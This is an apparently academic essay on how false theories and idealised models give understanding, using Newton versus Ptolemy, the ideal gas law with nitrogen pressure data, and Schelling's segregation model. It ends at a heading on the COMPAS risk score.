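Truthlikeness belongs to a theory as a whole, so true parts can make up for false ones. A truthlike theory must also be informative, so an empty truth such as "Mars is either moving or not moving" would not count. One measures truthlikeness by comparing the situations the theory allows with the actual one. Scientists have to decide how close these must be.

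Newton's theory does well by this standard. Niiniluoto describes it as an idealisation with the hidden assumption that 1/c is zero, where c is the speed of light, which means that light is infinitely fast. Mercury moves at about a six-thousandth of the speed of light, so the assumption causes only a small error.

Ptolemy's theory is close to the truth about the directions in which the planets appear, but not about where they are. It always places Venus nearer to us than the sun, so Venus should never look more than about half lit. With his telescope, Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which means that it passes behind the sun. Niiniluoto cites Bokulich's judgement that epicycles are fictions that do not explain, but Niiniluoto's conditions yield this result only if we have already decided which truths an explanation should be close to.

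### Success in place of truth

De Regt and Gijsbers (2017) argue in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding* that a theory need not be close to the truth to give understanding. They require instead that it be effective, meaning that it tends to produce correct predictions, practical applications and fruitful ideas for research. They count Newton's theory of gravitation as effective, along with the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. The phlogiston theory guided the experiments in which Henry Cavendish isolated hydrogen and Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen. They count neither astrology nor the theory that angels push the planets as effective.

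Ptolemy's theory seems to pass the test of effectiveness. It gave usable predictions for centuries, and Kepler's research on Mars began from the equant. De Regt and Gijsbers could therefore say that Ptolemy had some understanding of the planets, though less than Newton. But a theory in which angels push the planets along exactly the paths Newton calculated makes the same predictions about the planets as Newton's. The natural reply is that the angels contribute nothing to the predictions, which would be the same without them. This seems correct, but it judges the parts of a theory by what they contribute, whereas effectiveness is a property of the whole theory.

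Newton's force contributes something, even though general relativity has no such force. It depends on masses and distances, so one can calculate it for a comet or space probe that nobody has observed before. Ptolemy fitted each set of circles to a particular body, so nobody could use them to work out a probe's route to Mars.

Gurova (2021), in *The Uses of Truth*, compares effectiveness with a similar standard proposed by Kareem Khalifa, who wants to keep understanding close to truth. She argues that both standards ultimately concern the conclusions a theory lets people draw, and that people could hardly draw reliable conclusions from premises that were not at least partly true. If so, effectiveness may be a sign that a theory is partly right, though we would still want to know which part.

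### A Ptolemy more accurate than Newton

Enough circles can approximate any regular planetary motion as closely as one likes. A modern Ptolemy could therefore match the position of every planet to within an arcsecond, and could include a very slow circle to reproduce the 43 arcseconds a century of Mercury's motion that Newton's theory misses. This system would be more accurate about Mercury than Newton's theory, but hardly anyone would say it explained Mercury's motion better. So predictive accuracy does not separate Newton from Ptolemy.

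A better candidate is what each theory implies about how one thing depends on another. According to Newton, a planet twice as far from the sun accelerates a quarter as much, and Saturn would follow a different path without Jupiter. General relativity gives almost exactly the same results. In the improved Ptolemaic system, each planet has its own circles, so removing Jupiter would make no difference to Saturn. Adding more circles would not correct this. Dependence also explains why Copernicus's account of the planets' backward motion is better than Ptolemy's, even where their predictions agree. If the earth took two years to go round the sun, the intervals between backward motions would change for both Jupiter and Saturn, and only Copernicus's account implies this.

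This suggests that the domain for Niiniluoto's measure should be whatever the fact to be explained depends on. A false theory can explain the fact if it is close to the truth about that domain. Newton's theory meets this condition for the orbit of Mars, but not for the 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's perihelion precession that it leaves unexplained.

Ross would resist the inference that a theory explains because it is approximately correct, since he thinks that understanding consists only of true beliefs. He is replying to Catherine Elgin, who points out that astronomers understood the cosmos better as they moved from Copernicus to Kepler to Newton, although each theory was false. Ross answers that a false theory can lead people to true beliefs. He imagines two children who both believe, falsely, that humans descended from apes. One thinks that the change was gradual, and the other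 thinks that it happened overnight. The first understands evolution better. Ross also imagines two children with the same true beliefs. If one of them then comes to believe that humans descended from apes but infers nothing true from it, that child's understanding does not improve.

The examples are persuasive, and they allow Ptolemy some understanding, since he knew that the planets keep regular courses. But Ross says that the children's other beliefs are true "at least as generalisations or approximations", and the beliefs that a student takes from Newton are like this too. For example, the sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance only approximately. If the student had to give up every such belief, it seems that little of Newton's explanation would remain. Ross's account therefore needs a notion of approximate truth, but he points to a history of failed attempts to define it precisely.

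General relativity also limits what we can credit to Newton. He was very nearly right about how a planet's acceleration depends on the sun's mass and the planet's distance from it, but wrong that the sun exerts a force on the planet across empty space. If a student says that Mars goes round the sun because the sun is so massive, that explanation still holds under general relativity, though the further claim that the sun pulls on Mars does not.

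## The ideal gas: how a model with false assumptions could give understanding

Newton believed his law of gravitation, but physicists who use the ideal gas model know that some of its assumptions are false. Most philosophers of science agree that these false assumptions, called idealisations, help people understand real gases. They disagree about how these assumptions help and whether it matters that they are false.

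### How wrong the model is

The molecules of an ideal gas take up no room and exert no forces on one another. Real nitrogen molecules are about 0.37 nanometres across, and they attract one another at close range, which is why nitrogen turns into a liquid when cold enough. Molecules without size or forces would also never collide, but some versions of the model allow collisions. For example, *Gender in the Substance of Chemistry, Part 1* examines a textbook chapter that allows them if they are brief, infrequent and elastic.

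The table shows the pressure of one mole of nitrogen at smaller and smaller volumes, all at 300 K (27 °C). The measured pressures come from standard reference tables. One bar is roughly atmospheric pressure.

| Volume | Measured pressure (bar) | Ideal gas law (bar) | Van der Waals equation (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 litres | 1.0000 | 1.0002 | 0.9995 |
| 0.251 litres | 100 | 99.5 | 96 |
| 0.095 litres | 300 | 263 | 291 |
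| 0.068 litres | 500 | 367 | 555 |

Johannes van der Waals published his equation in 1873. It adds two corrections to the ideal gas law, pV = NkT:

(p + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT.

The constant b accounts for the size of the molecules, which leaves them less room to move in. The constant a accounts for the attraction between them. A molecule about to hit the wall has neighbours behind it but none in front, so they pull it back and it hits more gently. The number of molecules hitting the wall and the number pulling each one back are both proportional to N/V, so the drop in pressure is proportional to the square of N/V.

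At 500 bar the ideal gas law is 27 per cent too low, and the van der Waals equation is 11 per cent too high. But at 1 bar and at 100 bar the ideal gas law is more accurate, although its assumptions are less realistic. According to the van der Waals equation, at 100 bar the size of the molecules adds about 18 per cent to the ideal pressure, and their attraction subtracts about 22 per cent. The equation overestimates the attraction here, but it shows that the ideal gas law does so well at this pressure because the two large effects it leaves out nearly cancel. At 1 bar each effect is only about 0.2 per cent.

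### Why collisions hardly affect the pressure

The assumption that molecules never collide with each other is far from true. In nitrogen at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, each molecule collides about seven billion times a second and travels only about 70 nanometres between collisions. Yet deriving the pressure as if each molecule flew across the box and back without interruption gives almost exactly the right answer.

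When a molecule moving toward the wall hits an identical stationary one head-on, the first stops and the second moves off at the same speed, carrying the same momentum to the wall. Most collisions are less simple, but they all conserve total momentum and energy. In a gas at equilibrium, collisions produce molecules of any given velocity as often as they remove them, so the wall receives the same number of impacts at each speed as it would without collisions.

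This is not quite exact, because in each collision the momentum jumps ahead by one molecular diameter. In a thin gas, the jump is only 0.37 nanometres in every 70, which makes little difference. In a crowded gas, the jumps add up, and molecules hit the wall more often. Van der Waals's constant b allows for this effect, so if the size of the molecules matters to the pressure, their collisions do too.

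Collisions between molecules strongly affect other behaviour of a gas, such as how fast a smell spreads. In 1858 the Dutch scientist C. H. D. Buys Ballot objected that if the kinetic theory were right and molecules moved at hundreds of metres per second, a smell should cross a room almost at once. Rudolf Clausius replied that the molecules keep colliding with one another. A model without collisions gives the right pressure but predicts that smells spread far too fast.

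Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, see a further problem with assuming that gas molecules don't interact. They think this assumption contradicts the ideal gas law that physicists derive from it, because a gas needs some interaction between its molecules to settle into a state with a definite temperature and pressure. This may be too strong, since the molecules could also reach such a state by exchanging energy with the container's walls.

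### What the false assumption contributes

The philosopher Michael Strevens, in his 2008 book *Depth*, holds that an explanation should contain only difference-makers. To find them, we start with causes that guarantee the outcome and remove whatever the outcome does not need. Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives the example of Sam, who is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs bought at midday. Sam would have been sick whatever time the eggs were bought, so the time does not belong in the explanation.

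On this view, an idealisation is a conspicuous way of marking something as irrelevant. A physicist who derives Boyle's law (the Boyle–Charles law at a fixed temperature) from molecules that never collide is pointing out that collisions make no difference to the law. Collisions may still affect the exact pressure, because, as Crooked Timber's *Idealisations in Economics* explains, a factor can be relevant to a quantity's exact value but not to its approximate value.

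Weatherson adds that Strevens wants us to read idealisations loosely, as we read the remark that Brazil is triangular. If an economist assumes that finding out the price of petrol costs drivers nothing, we should take this to mean that it costs them little, and how little depends on what the economist wants to explain. This loose reading works better for petrol prices than for collisions. Seven billion collisions a second is not close to none, so the reading has to be that their effect on the pressure is close to zero.

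Strevens's account works well for nitrogen at 1 bar but less well at 100 bar. At the higher pressure, the ideal gas law is still accurate to half a per cent, but the attractive forces between molecules make a difference, because without them the pressure would be about a fifth higher. A student who concluded from the assumption of no forces that forces were irrelevant would be wrong, even though the calculated pressure was nearly right.

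Catherine Elgin gives such assumptions, which she calls felicitous falsehoods, another role. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that some real regularities show up only when we make these assumptions, because too much information would hide the pattern. According to a review of her book *True Enough*, she requires an inaccurate model to exemplify features that it shares with reality. A tailor's swatch, for example, exemplifies the colour and weave it shares with the finished suit, but not the suit's size. Similarly, a model gas without collisions between molecules exemplifies a feature of real gases, that their pressure is the combined effect of molecules striking the walls. Without collisions between molecules to follow, we can see directly how the pressure depends on the number of molecules and their speed.

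To learn from a swatch, we have to know which of its features to attend to. In the gas without collisions, each molecule returns to the same wall at perfectly regular intervals, which no molecule in a real gas does. We can't tell from the model alone which of its features real gases share. Elgin does allow that whether an assumption is acceptable depends on how people use it. The assumption that molecules are points with no forces between them is "true enough" as a step in deriving the gas law, but not as a central claim about what gases are.

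Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, accepts this but thinks that acceptability also depends on what the person wants to understand. In her view, someone understands a phenomenon by grasping a causal pattern that it fits and that is relevant to the person's interests. A causal pattern is a regularity, possibly with exceptions, in how changing one thing changes another. Her example is a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day. The can fits the pattern that heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure. The car fits the pattern of the greenhouse effect, since sunlight enters through the windows more easily than infrared radiation from the warm seats escapes. Which pattern gives understanding depends on whether someone is asking about the can or the car.

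For Potochnik, the assumption that molecules do not collide is acceptable if it helps someone see the pattern connecting heat and pressure, but not if they want to know why smells spread slowly. Unlike Strevens, she allows idealisations of factors that make a difference, provided they do not obscure the pattern. She could still accept the ideal gas law as an explanation of why the pressure of a gas at 100 bar rises when it gets hotter. Her verdict on that case seems better than Strevens's, although her standard is less definite, because someone has to judge how much distortion is too much. Will Fleisher has since extended this view of idealisations to explanations of AI systems.

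Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa think that these philosophers all give the falsehood too much credit. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the false part of an idealisation is merely convenient. It makes calculations easier and draws attention to certain things, but only the true parts contribute to understanding. They support this with the virial equation, which physicists can make as accurate as they like by adding terms:

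pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B represents the interactions between pairs of molecules, C those between groups of three, and so on. For one mole of nitrogen at 300 K, B is about −4.5 cubic centimetres. If the gas fills 24,900 cubic centimetres, B/V is about −0.0002, and the later terms are smaller still. The right-hand side is then almost exactly 1, which gives the ideal gas law without the assumption that molecules do not collide.

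Sullivan and Khalifa also argue that if these terms had turned out to be large, the assumption of no interactions would have wrongly marked interactions as irrelevant. So the assumption is a reliable guide only where it agrees with the more accurate calculation. They argue that this applies to Elgin as well as to Strevens, because exemplifying a feature is just another way of drawing attention to it. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* defends a reading of Elgin closer to their own view, on which the falsehoods have only instrumental value and do not provide understanding by themselves.

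A critic could reply that physicists might never have noticed that interactions were irrelevant without the simpler model. Sullivan and Khalifa answer with an absurd case in which people can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no bearing on gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The pretence leads these people to a truth, but Sullivan and Khalifa think that valuing it for this reason would tie an idea's value too closely to the quirks of the people who use it.

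### Whether the false parts can be separated from the true ones

Sullivan and Khalifa, like Strevens, credit a model's success to its true parts. Collin Rice thinks this is often impossible. His *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (2019) lists six assumptions behind the ideal gas law that no real gas satisfies in full. Besides the absence of molecular volume and forces, they include the assumptions that the molecules' velocities are statistically independent and that the molecules obey Newton's mechanics. Without the six assumptions, he argues, the statistical methods that physicists use would no longer apply, so no explanation would be left to credit to the true parts. In his view, the model distorts the gas as a whole, and we cannot confine the distortion to features that do not matter.

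The objection is more convincing for the six assumptions together than for the assumption about collisions. Physicists can drop that one and keep the others, as the textbook version with brief collisions does, and still get the same law. Rice also holds that the theory's bell-shaped distribution of molecular velocities applies only to ideal gases. But in classical physics, forces that depend only on the molecules' positions don't change this distribution once the gas reaches equilibrium, so that part of the model remains correct when physicists include those forces.

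Rice has a stronger case with the boiling of a liquid, one of the phase transitions discussed in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (Rice 2018). In the standard mathematics, a perfectly abrupt change from liquid to gas requires infinitely many particles, so physicists cannot remove this false assumption and still derive the abrupt change. One reply is to read "infinite" as loosely as Weatherson reads "zero". With 10²³ molecules, the change is so close to perfectly abrupt that no instrument could detect the difference, so the infinite model is very nearly right about everything we observe. But this does not fully answer Rice, who could say that physicists still need the infinite case to work out why the change happens.

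Rice argues that a model that distorts nearly everything can still explain something because of universality, the fact that systems made of very different parts can behave alike on a large scale. In one model of a fluid, particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. No real fluid is like this, but the model reproduces many of the ways real fluids flow. If physicists can show that the model and the fluid belong to the same universality class, they can use the model to find out what the flow depends on.

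This is a good account of how such models work, but it brings Rice closer to Strevens than their disagreement suggests. Showing that two systems belong to the same class largely means showing which of their details make no difference to the behaviour they share, and the claim that these details make no difference has to be true. Rice also argues in *Understanding Realism* that understanding can be factive even when the models that produce it are inaccurate.

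### Whether understanding has to be true

Khalifa once defended nearly the opposite of his present view. He is a co-author of *Non-Factive Understanding*, which sets out what it would take for understanding not to require truth. There would have to be some claim such that:

- the claim is false;
- accepting it provides understanding of something; and
- people would not understand that thing better if they gave the claim up or replaced it with a more accurate one.

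Copernicus's circular orbits fail the last condition, because Kepler's ellipses gave a better understanding of the planets. Doyle and colleagues argue that the assumption of non-interacting molecules meets it. In their view, the virial equation better explains why interactions are irrelevant to the ideal gas law, but the simpler derivation makes it clearer that they are, with much less calculation. Physicists also still use the simpler derivation, whereas they gave up Ptolemy's theory long ago.

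They add that the virial equation yields the ideal gas law only with another idealisation, a gas with infinitely many molecules in an infinite volume. That may be so if the law must be derived exactly. But real nitrogen obeys the law only approximately, and the small value of B/V is enough to explain why it comes within 0.02 per cent of the law at atmospheric pressure.

Their example of liquid helium is more of a challenge. Physicists can predict that it will change into a new state at 3.3 K by treating it as a gas whose atoms do not interact, which is plainly false of a liquid. Helium does change at 2.17 K, into a superfluid, which flows without friction. The predicted temperature is about 50 per cent too high, but Doyle and colleagues point out that the false model does predict the new state, and say that a more realistic one does not. This shows that an idealisation can lead to a discovery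 even when it is far from the truth. It is weaker evidence that physicists understood the superfluid through the model, since a model that ignores the forces between atoms cannot account for whatever those forces do to lower the temperature of the change.

Khalifa later stopped assuming that an idealisation's value for knowledge comes partly from its vividness and ease of calculation. He and Sullivan now distinguish understanding a phenomenon from understanding a model's account of it, which they call legibility. They accept that a scientist may need a legible model to understand anything, but deny that legibility is therefore part of what makes understanding valuable. Similarly, large print can help someone read a book without being part of what they learn from it.

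Angela Potochnik replies to views of this kind in *Abandoning Veritism*. Veritism here is the view that whatever explains must be true, or at least approximately true. Potochnik argues that philosophers have treated it as the natural starting point without good reason, and that it makes ordinary scientific practice look odd, though she does not try to show that it is impossible to maintain. Scientists go on using the ideal gas law when they have more accurate equations, and they use different models of the same gas for different purposes without trying to combine them. If the aim were to get as close to the truth as possible, she says, we would expect them to keep replacing idealisations with something more accurate.

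Sullivan and Khalifa can explain this practice by convenience, since people also round off numbers when they know the exact ones. Potochnik has a deeper reason for rejecting their view. She thinks understanding is a state of mind as well as a success in getting something right, so an idealisation that makes a pattern graspable contributes to the understanding itself. She still thinks explanations must meet some standard of accuracy, and Sullivan and Khalifa agree that people often need idealisations. They disagree mostly about whether to count being able to grasp something as part of understanding it or as a condition for understanding it.

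The choice matters for someone who could take in the virial equation as easily as most physicists take in the ideal gas law. Sullivan and Khalifa would say that this person could drop the idealisation and lose nothing. Potochnik holds that more accurate equations obscure what thin gases have in common, because the constants in those equations differ from one gas to another. But a person who saw that B/V was tiny for nitrogen, helium and every other thin gas would have grasped what they have in common, so Sullivan and Khalifa seem to be right about this example. Potochnik's case is better where no single accurate theory contains the pattern. She mentions the finding that cooperation can benefit everyone who takes part, which game theorists apply to bacteria and to governments. It is hard to imagine one realistic model of both that would produce that finding.

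### What a user of the model has to know

Engineers often use equations whose constants they have fitted to measurements. Doyle and colleagues mention one with eight constants. At high pressures such an equation can be far more accurate than the ideal gas law, but accuracy alone does not make it explanatory, just as it does not for the tide formula fitted to harbour records. Each account of the ideal gas requires more than accuracy. Elgin requires a feature that the model shares with the gas and displays. Strevens requires information about which factors make a difference, and Potochnik requires a causal pattern. Sullivan and Khalifa require truths about what the behaviour of the gas depends on.

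None of these philosophers appeals to familiarity either. Potochnik mentions that idealisations let scientists reuse methods they already know, but she does not say that this is why the methods give understanding. The assumption that molecules never collide makes the gas less familiar, because billiard balls are best known for colliding.

To use the assumption safely, someone needs to know what it can explain and the range in which it works. It is harmless when explaining the pressure of a thin gas, but it ruins an explanation of how a smell spreads. Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, points out that the ideal gas law is exactly true of point masses that do not interact, so any doubt is about how closely a real gas resembles them. One way to find out is to compare the law with measurements, which the University of Texas at Austin's *Scientific Models* recommends for learning when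 a model's assumptions are valid.

Comparing only a model's final result with measurement can mislead. A student who checked the ideal gas law against the measured pressure of nitrogen at 100 bar would find an error of half a per cent and might conclude that molecular size and attraction hardly mattered. In fact the two effects cancel each other out, but to discover this the student would have to add them to the calculation one at a time, or repeat the measurement at a much lower temperature, where attraction has more influence.

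How much of this someone needs to know depends on what they are doing. A technician who uses the ideal gas law to calculate how much nitrogen a 10-litre cylinder holds at 300 bar and 300 K will get about 3.4 kilograms, when the cylinder actually holds just under 3. But the law is enough for the technician to know not to leave the cylinder in the sun, because it correctly implies that the pressure will rise, although it underestimates the increase.

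## Schelling's model of segregation: whether a model must resemble what it explains

The economist Thomas Schelling used counters on a board to work out the best-known model of why black and white Americans live in different neighbourhoods. Such a model is much harder to check than the ideal gas law, which we can test by measuring the pressure of a real gas. Schelling's board also looks nothing like a city. Many philosophers think a model informs us about something by being similar to it, so his model is a good test of the claim that similarity explains.

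### From mild preferences to separate areas

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, scattered two kinds of counter at random over a board and left about 30 per cent of the squares empty. The counters stood for households of two colours. He then followed a simple procedure:

1. Look at the counters on the eight squares around a given counter (fewer at the edge of the board). These are its neighbours.
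2. If too small a share of them are of its own kind, the counter is discontented.
3. Move a discontented counter to the nearest empty square where the share is large enough, counting distance in horizontal and vertical steps.
4. Repeat until no counter is discontented.

A board of four rows and four columns is small enough to work by hand. Xs and Os fill it alternately, like the colours of a chessboard, and a counter is content if at least one-third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Every counter is content at first, because that share is one-third at the corners, two-fifths along the edges and a half in the middle. Two Xs and two Os then leave, which gives the first position in the table. At each turn, the first discontented counter in reading order moves, and ties between empty squares are settled in the same order.

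| Start | After move 1 | After move 2 | After move 3 | After move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – O X O | – O – O | – O – O | O O – O | O O O O |
| O – O X | O X O X | O X O – | – X O – | – X O – |
| X – X O | X – X O | X X X O | X X X O | X X X O |
| – X O X | – X O X | – X O X | – X O X | – X – X |

The X in the top row has only one X among its four neighbours, so it moves to the second row. Its old neighbour at the right-hand edge was content until then, but now has one X among four neighbours and moves to the third row. These two arrivals leave the O at the left-hand edge with one O among four neighbours, and it moves up into the corner. Finally, the O in the bottom row, which was discontented from the start, moves to the top. Every counter is now content. The average share of like neighbours has risen from 44 to 69 per cent, although no counter needed more than a third of its neighbours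 to be like itself.

Schelling's main board had 13 rows, 16 columns and 138 counters. When he required half of a counter's neighbours to be of its own kind, the average share of like neighbours rose from about half to between four-fifths and five-sixths. Requiring about a third produced segregation he called "slight", with like neighbours making up less than three-fifths of the total.

Later versions produce more segregation than Schelling's. NetLogo's *Segregation*, a widely used computer version, reports that when each counter requires 30 per cent of its neighbours to be of its own kind, the average reaches 70 per cent. In the version described in Runestone Academy's *Segregation*, the same requirement gives 76 per cent after ten rounds. Rounding probably accounts for some of the difference from Schelling's figure. Thirty per cent of eight neighbours is 2.4, so a counter with eight neighbours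 needs three of its own kind, while Schelling's needed only two. He found that segregation rose steeply as the requirement went from about 35 to 50 per cent, so one extra neighbour can make a large difference.

Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, shows that James Sakoda had described an early version of a more general checkerboard model before Schelling, in a 1949 dissertation. Hegselmann gives the usual lesson of Schelling's version, that massive segregation does not require a strong preference for it.

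### Similarity in relevant respects

The philosopher Ronald Giere proposed in 1988 that scientists who use a model claim that it is similar to a real system in certain respects and to certain degrees. Someone might claim, for example, that Schelling's board is like Chicago in that households move when too few of their neighbours share their colour. That claim can be true even though the board differs from Chicago in other respects, such as being made of squares.

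Nelson Goodman (1970), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, had already argued that similarity is of little use in philosophy. Any two things have some property in common, so everything is similar to everything else in some respect. Which respects matter depends on who is comparing. At an airport, a bystander might sort suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight and the passengers by owner. Once we have said that two suitcases both weigh 20 kilograms, we add nothing by saying that they are similar in weight.

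Giere avoids the first part of this objection by requiring scientists to state the respects in which a model is similar to its target. But then the stated property seems to do the explaining, and calling the model "similar" only means that it has the property too. Some respects are also useless for explanation. Salad dressing separates into two layers, much as a segregated city separates into two areas, but no one would use salad dressing to explain segregation in Chicago.

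Goodman made another objection about pictures. A portrait resembles its sitter exactly as much as the sitter resembles the portrait, but the sitter doesn't depict the portrait. The same reasoning applies to explanation, because if the board explained Chicago by resembling it, Chicago would also explain the board.

Weisberg, in *Getting Serious about Similarity*, tries to make the similarity view precise by using the work of the psychologist Amos Tversky. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Tversky treated each thing as a collection of features and measured similarity by weighing the features two things share against those that only one of them has. Gawron (2015) gives one of Tversky's formulas. If A and B are the features of two things a and b, the similarity of a to b is

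f(A and B) ÷ [f(A and B) + α f(A only) + β f(B only)],

where f measures how much a set of features matters, and α and β are weights.

Suppose that all features matter equally, and that the board and Chicago share three. The board has one feature that Chicago lacks, say its uniform squares, and Chicago has twenty that the board lacks. If α is 1 and β is 0, the similarity of the board to Chicago is 3/4, but the similarity of Chicago to the board is 3/23, or about 0.13. So similarity need not be symmetric, though Goodman assumed it was.

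This answers Goodman's premise but not his objection. If we set α to 0 and β to 1, the two figures change places, but nobody thinks Chicago would then explain the board. The weights reflect what a modeller cares about, while the direction of an explanation depends on what produces what, as the example of the flagpole and its shadow showed. A better answer is that people use the board to claim that households' preferences produced the separation in Chicago. The board explains nothing without this claim, which runs from cause to effect.

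The measure also depends on knowing what it is for a model and a city to share a feature. Khosrowi, in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, considers three possibilities and finds serious problems with all of them. The features might be identical, but a rule about counters is not identical to a family's wish to live near people like themselves. They might be quantitatively close enough, but many features are not quantities. Or they might be similar enough, but then the account of similarity is circular.

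### A fluid made of hopping particles

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, reject the search for shared features altogether. They think some models explain because we can show that the details in which real systems differ are irrelevant. Their main example is the model fluid on a hexagonal grid that Rice also uses in his work on idealisation.

Povich (2016) describes the rules of a grid model of fluid flow in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*. Each particle sits at a point of the grid, facing in one of six directions, and at every step it moves to the next point in that direction. When particles collide and their momenta cancel, as when two meet head-on, their directions turn by 60 degrees. Water moving smoothly through a pipe flows fastest in the middle, and at three-quarters of that speed halfway to the wall. According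 to *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, which defends Batterman and Rice, the model reproduces this profile when the motion of many particles is averaged.

Batterman and Rice accept that the grid and real fluids have three features in common. Particles affect only others nearby, collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum, and the fluid behaves the same way in every direction. But they deny that these shared features are why the model explains. They think we also need to know why the features are necessary, why everything else is irrelevant and why such different systems share them.

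They think a method called renormalisation answers these questions. In a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, a physicist might replace every block of four with a single magnet pointing the way most of them do, rescale the grid and repeat the process. Each round removes detail. Systems that end up in the same final state belong to the same universality class, and the differences between them that the averaging removed don't affect their large-scale behaviour.

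Marc Lange's 2015 reply, *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, makes three objections. The first is a version of Goodman's point about direction. Water and the grid belong to the same class, so if membership lets the grid explain water, it should also let water explain the grid, but scientists never explain simple models by messy real systems. Lange also argues that belonging to the class is itself a shared feature, so the account becomes the kind it was meant to replace. Finally, he argues that an explanation of a fluid's behaviour by a symmetry is not incomplete just because someone can ask why the symmetry holds.

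*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that Lange has mistaken the explanandum. Batterman and Rice want to explain why many different systems flow alike, and in such an explanation the model is not the explanans and no particular fluid is the explanandum. This answers the objection about direction but concedes a lot, because a grid that is not the explanans is no longer an example of a model that explains while sharing almost nothing with its target. The explanation comes from the renormalisation argument, and the grid is one more system that the argument covers.

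Povich agrees with Lange that shared features provide the explanation. He argues that renormalisation shows that details are irrelevant but not why. Similarly, knowing that the cerebellum appears to be irrelevant to consciousness, despite having more neurons than the cerebral cortex, doesn't explain why. Renormalisation also doesn't show why water has the required symmetry and some liquid crystals lack it. To find out, physicists have to study the particles. Liquid crystals often have rod-shaped particles, which give the fluid a preferred direction, so the usual equations for fluids need additions to describe it.

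The liquid crystals also suggest why the three features matter, since the fluid flows differently without the symmetry. Povich concludes that the grid explains because it correctly represents what the flow depends on. Rice (2020), in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, partly agrees. He now says that sharing a universality class is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation, and that models explain by showing how a behaviour would have differed if certain features had been different. He still denies that a model must accurately represent the causes that make the difference.

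The grid therefore shows that the resemblance can be slight, provided it lies in the features that matter. When Schelling moved the counters in a different order, the final board was different but still clearly segregated. This is a reason to think that the order of moves does not affect whether the board ends up segregated, but not that banks, landlords and incomes are irrelevant to segregation in Chicago.

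### What the board explains about a real city

Philosophers often call very simple, highly idealised models of this kind "toy models". In *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann distinguish embedded toy models from autonomous ones. Embedded toy models belong to a well-confirmed theory, as a model of a single planet circling the sun belongs to Newton's mechanics. Autonomous toy models, such as Schelling's, belong to no such theory. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann argue that an embedded model can give how-actually understanding under certain conditions, but that an autonomous one is sometimes best seen as giving how-possibly understanding.

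A how-possibly explanation can still correct a mistake. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, which compares scientific toy models with simple stand-ins for AI models, Páez describes Till Grüne-Yanoff's view that a toy model can challenge a belief about what is impossible. Someone who sees a map of a sharply divided city might conclude that its residents must strongly dislike living together. Schelling's board shows that this doesn't follow. The board doesn't have to resemble any actual city to show this, but people must be able to behave as the counters do.

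The same reasoning limits what we can learn from a match between the board and a map. In one trial, Schelling required each counter to have three of its own kind on the eight surrounding squares and ignored the other kind. Just over 75 per cent of neighbours ended up alike, almost as many as when he had required a majority or an even split. He concluded that one usually cannot infer people's motives from the overall pattern. A map of Chicago might therefore match the board closely even if the city's residents had quite different motives from those he assumed, or had no choice about where to live.

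For much of the twentieth century, agreements written into property deeds barred black buyers from many American neighbourhoods, and federal officials treated black areas as too risky for insured mortgages. These practices would have divided cities even if nobody had minded who lived next door. Schelling deliberately left organised discrimination and differences in income out of his model. He said they were no less important for that, and that his own subject, the effect of individual choices, might rank third after them on grounds of civil rights and social equity. *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful, but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation as practised in America.

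That may be right about the origins of segregation, but the model could still help explain why segregation lasts. Schelling pointed out that if both groups have a lower limit on how small a minority they will be part of, complete segregation is stable because nobody will move first. He also suggested that removing economic differences might not undo a segregated system they had helped to create. Mild preferences could therefore keep a city divided long after the laws that divided it had gone. Explaining this persistence may be a more promising use of the model than the usual one, which is to explain how segregation arises.

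Finding out whether preferences actually play this role requires studying people. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* uses Schelling's board to introduce a problem about opaque AI models. Sullivan says that the board at first explained no real segregation, because no evidence connected preferences with its actual causes, and credits work that William Clark published in 1991 and 1992 with limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause.

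People's reported preferences are also not always mild. In a 1976 survey of Detroit by Reynolds Farley and colleagues, most white residents said they would not move into a neighbourhood that was a third black, while most black residents preferred an even mix. This supports the assumption that neighbours' colour matters to people, but not that everyone has the same modest requirement. If the white residents of Detroit acted as they said they would, strong preferences helped to divide the city, and Schelling's surprising result, that mild preferences can be enough, was not needed to explain the division. Surveys also leave unclear what people are trying to get or avoid. As Schelling noted, some may treat colour as a sign of poverty, and a black family may stay out of a white area because they expect hostility there.

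Sullivan's claim that the board explained nothing until the evidence came in needs qualifying. If preferences were already dividing cities in 1971, an account that cited them was correct then, as Hempel and Oppenheim would have insisted. But Sullivan is mainly concerned with understanding, and someone with no reason to believe an account can hardly claim to understand anything by it, even if it is true.

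A similar model therefore explains an outcome only if it is joined to a true claim about what the outcome depends on, and anyone who relies on the explanation needs evidence for that claim. Schelling's board requires that households in a particular city move because of their neighbours' colour, and that the city would be less divided if they did not. In the small example above, two of the four moves came from counters that met the condition for staying until a like neighbour left or unlike ones arrived. Researchers could look for the same sequence among real households by comparing streets where rents, schools and access to mortgages stayed the same. If families moved out at the same rate whoever moved in next door, the model would be wrong about that city, even if the final board closely matched the map.

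## The COMPAS risk score: explaining an opaque model by a simpler one

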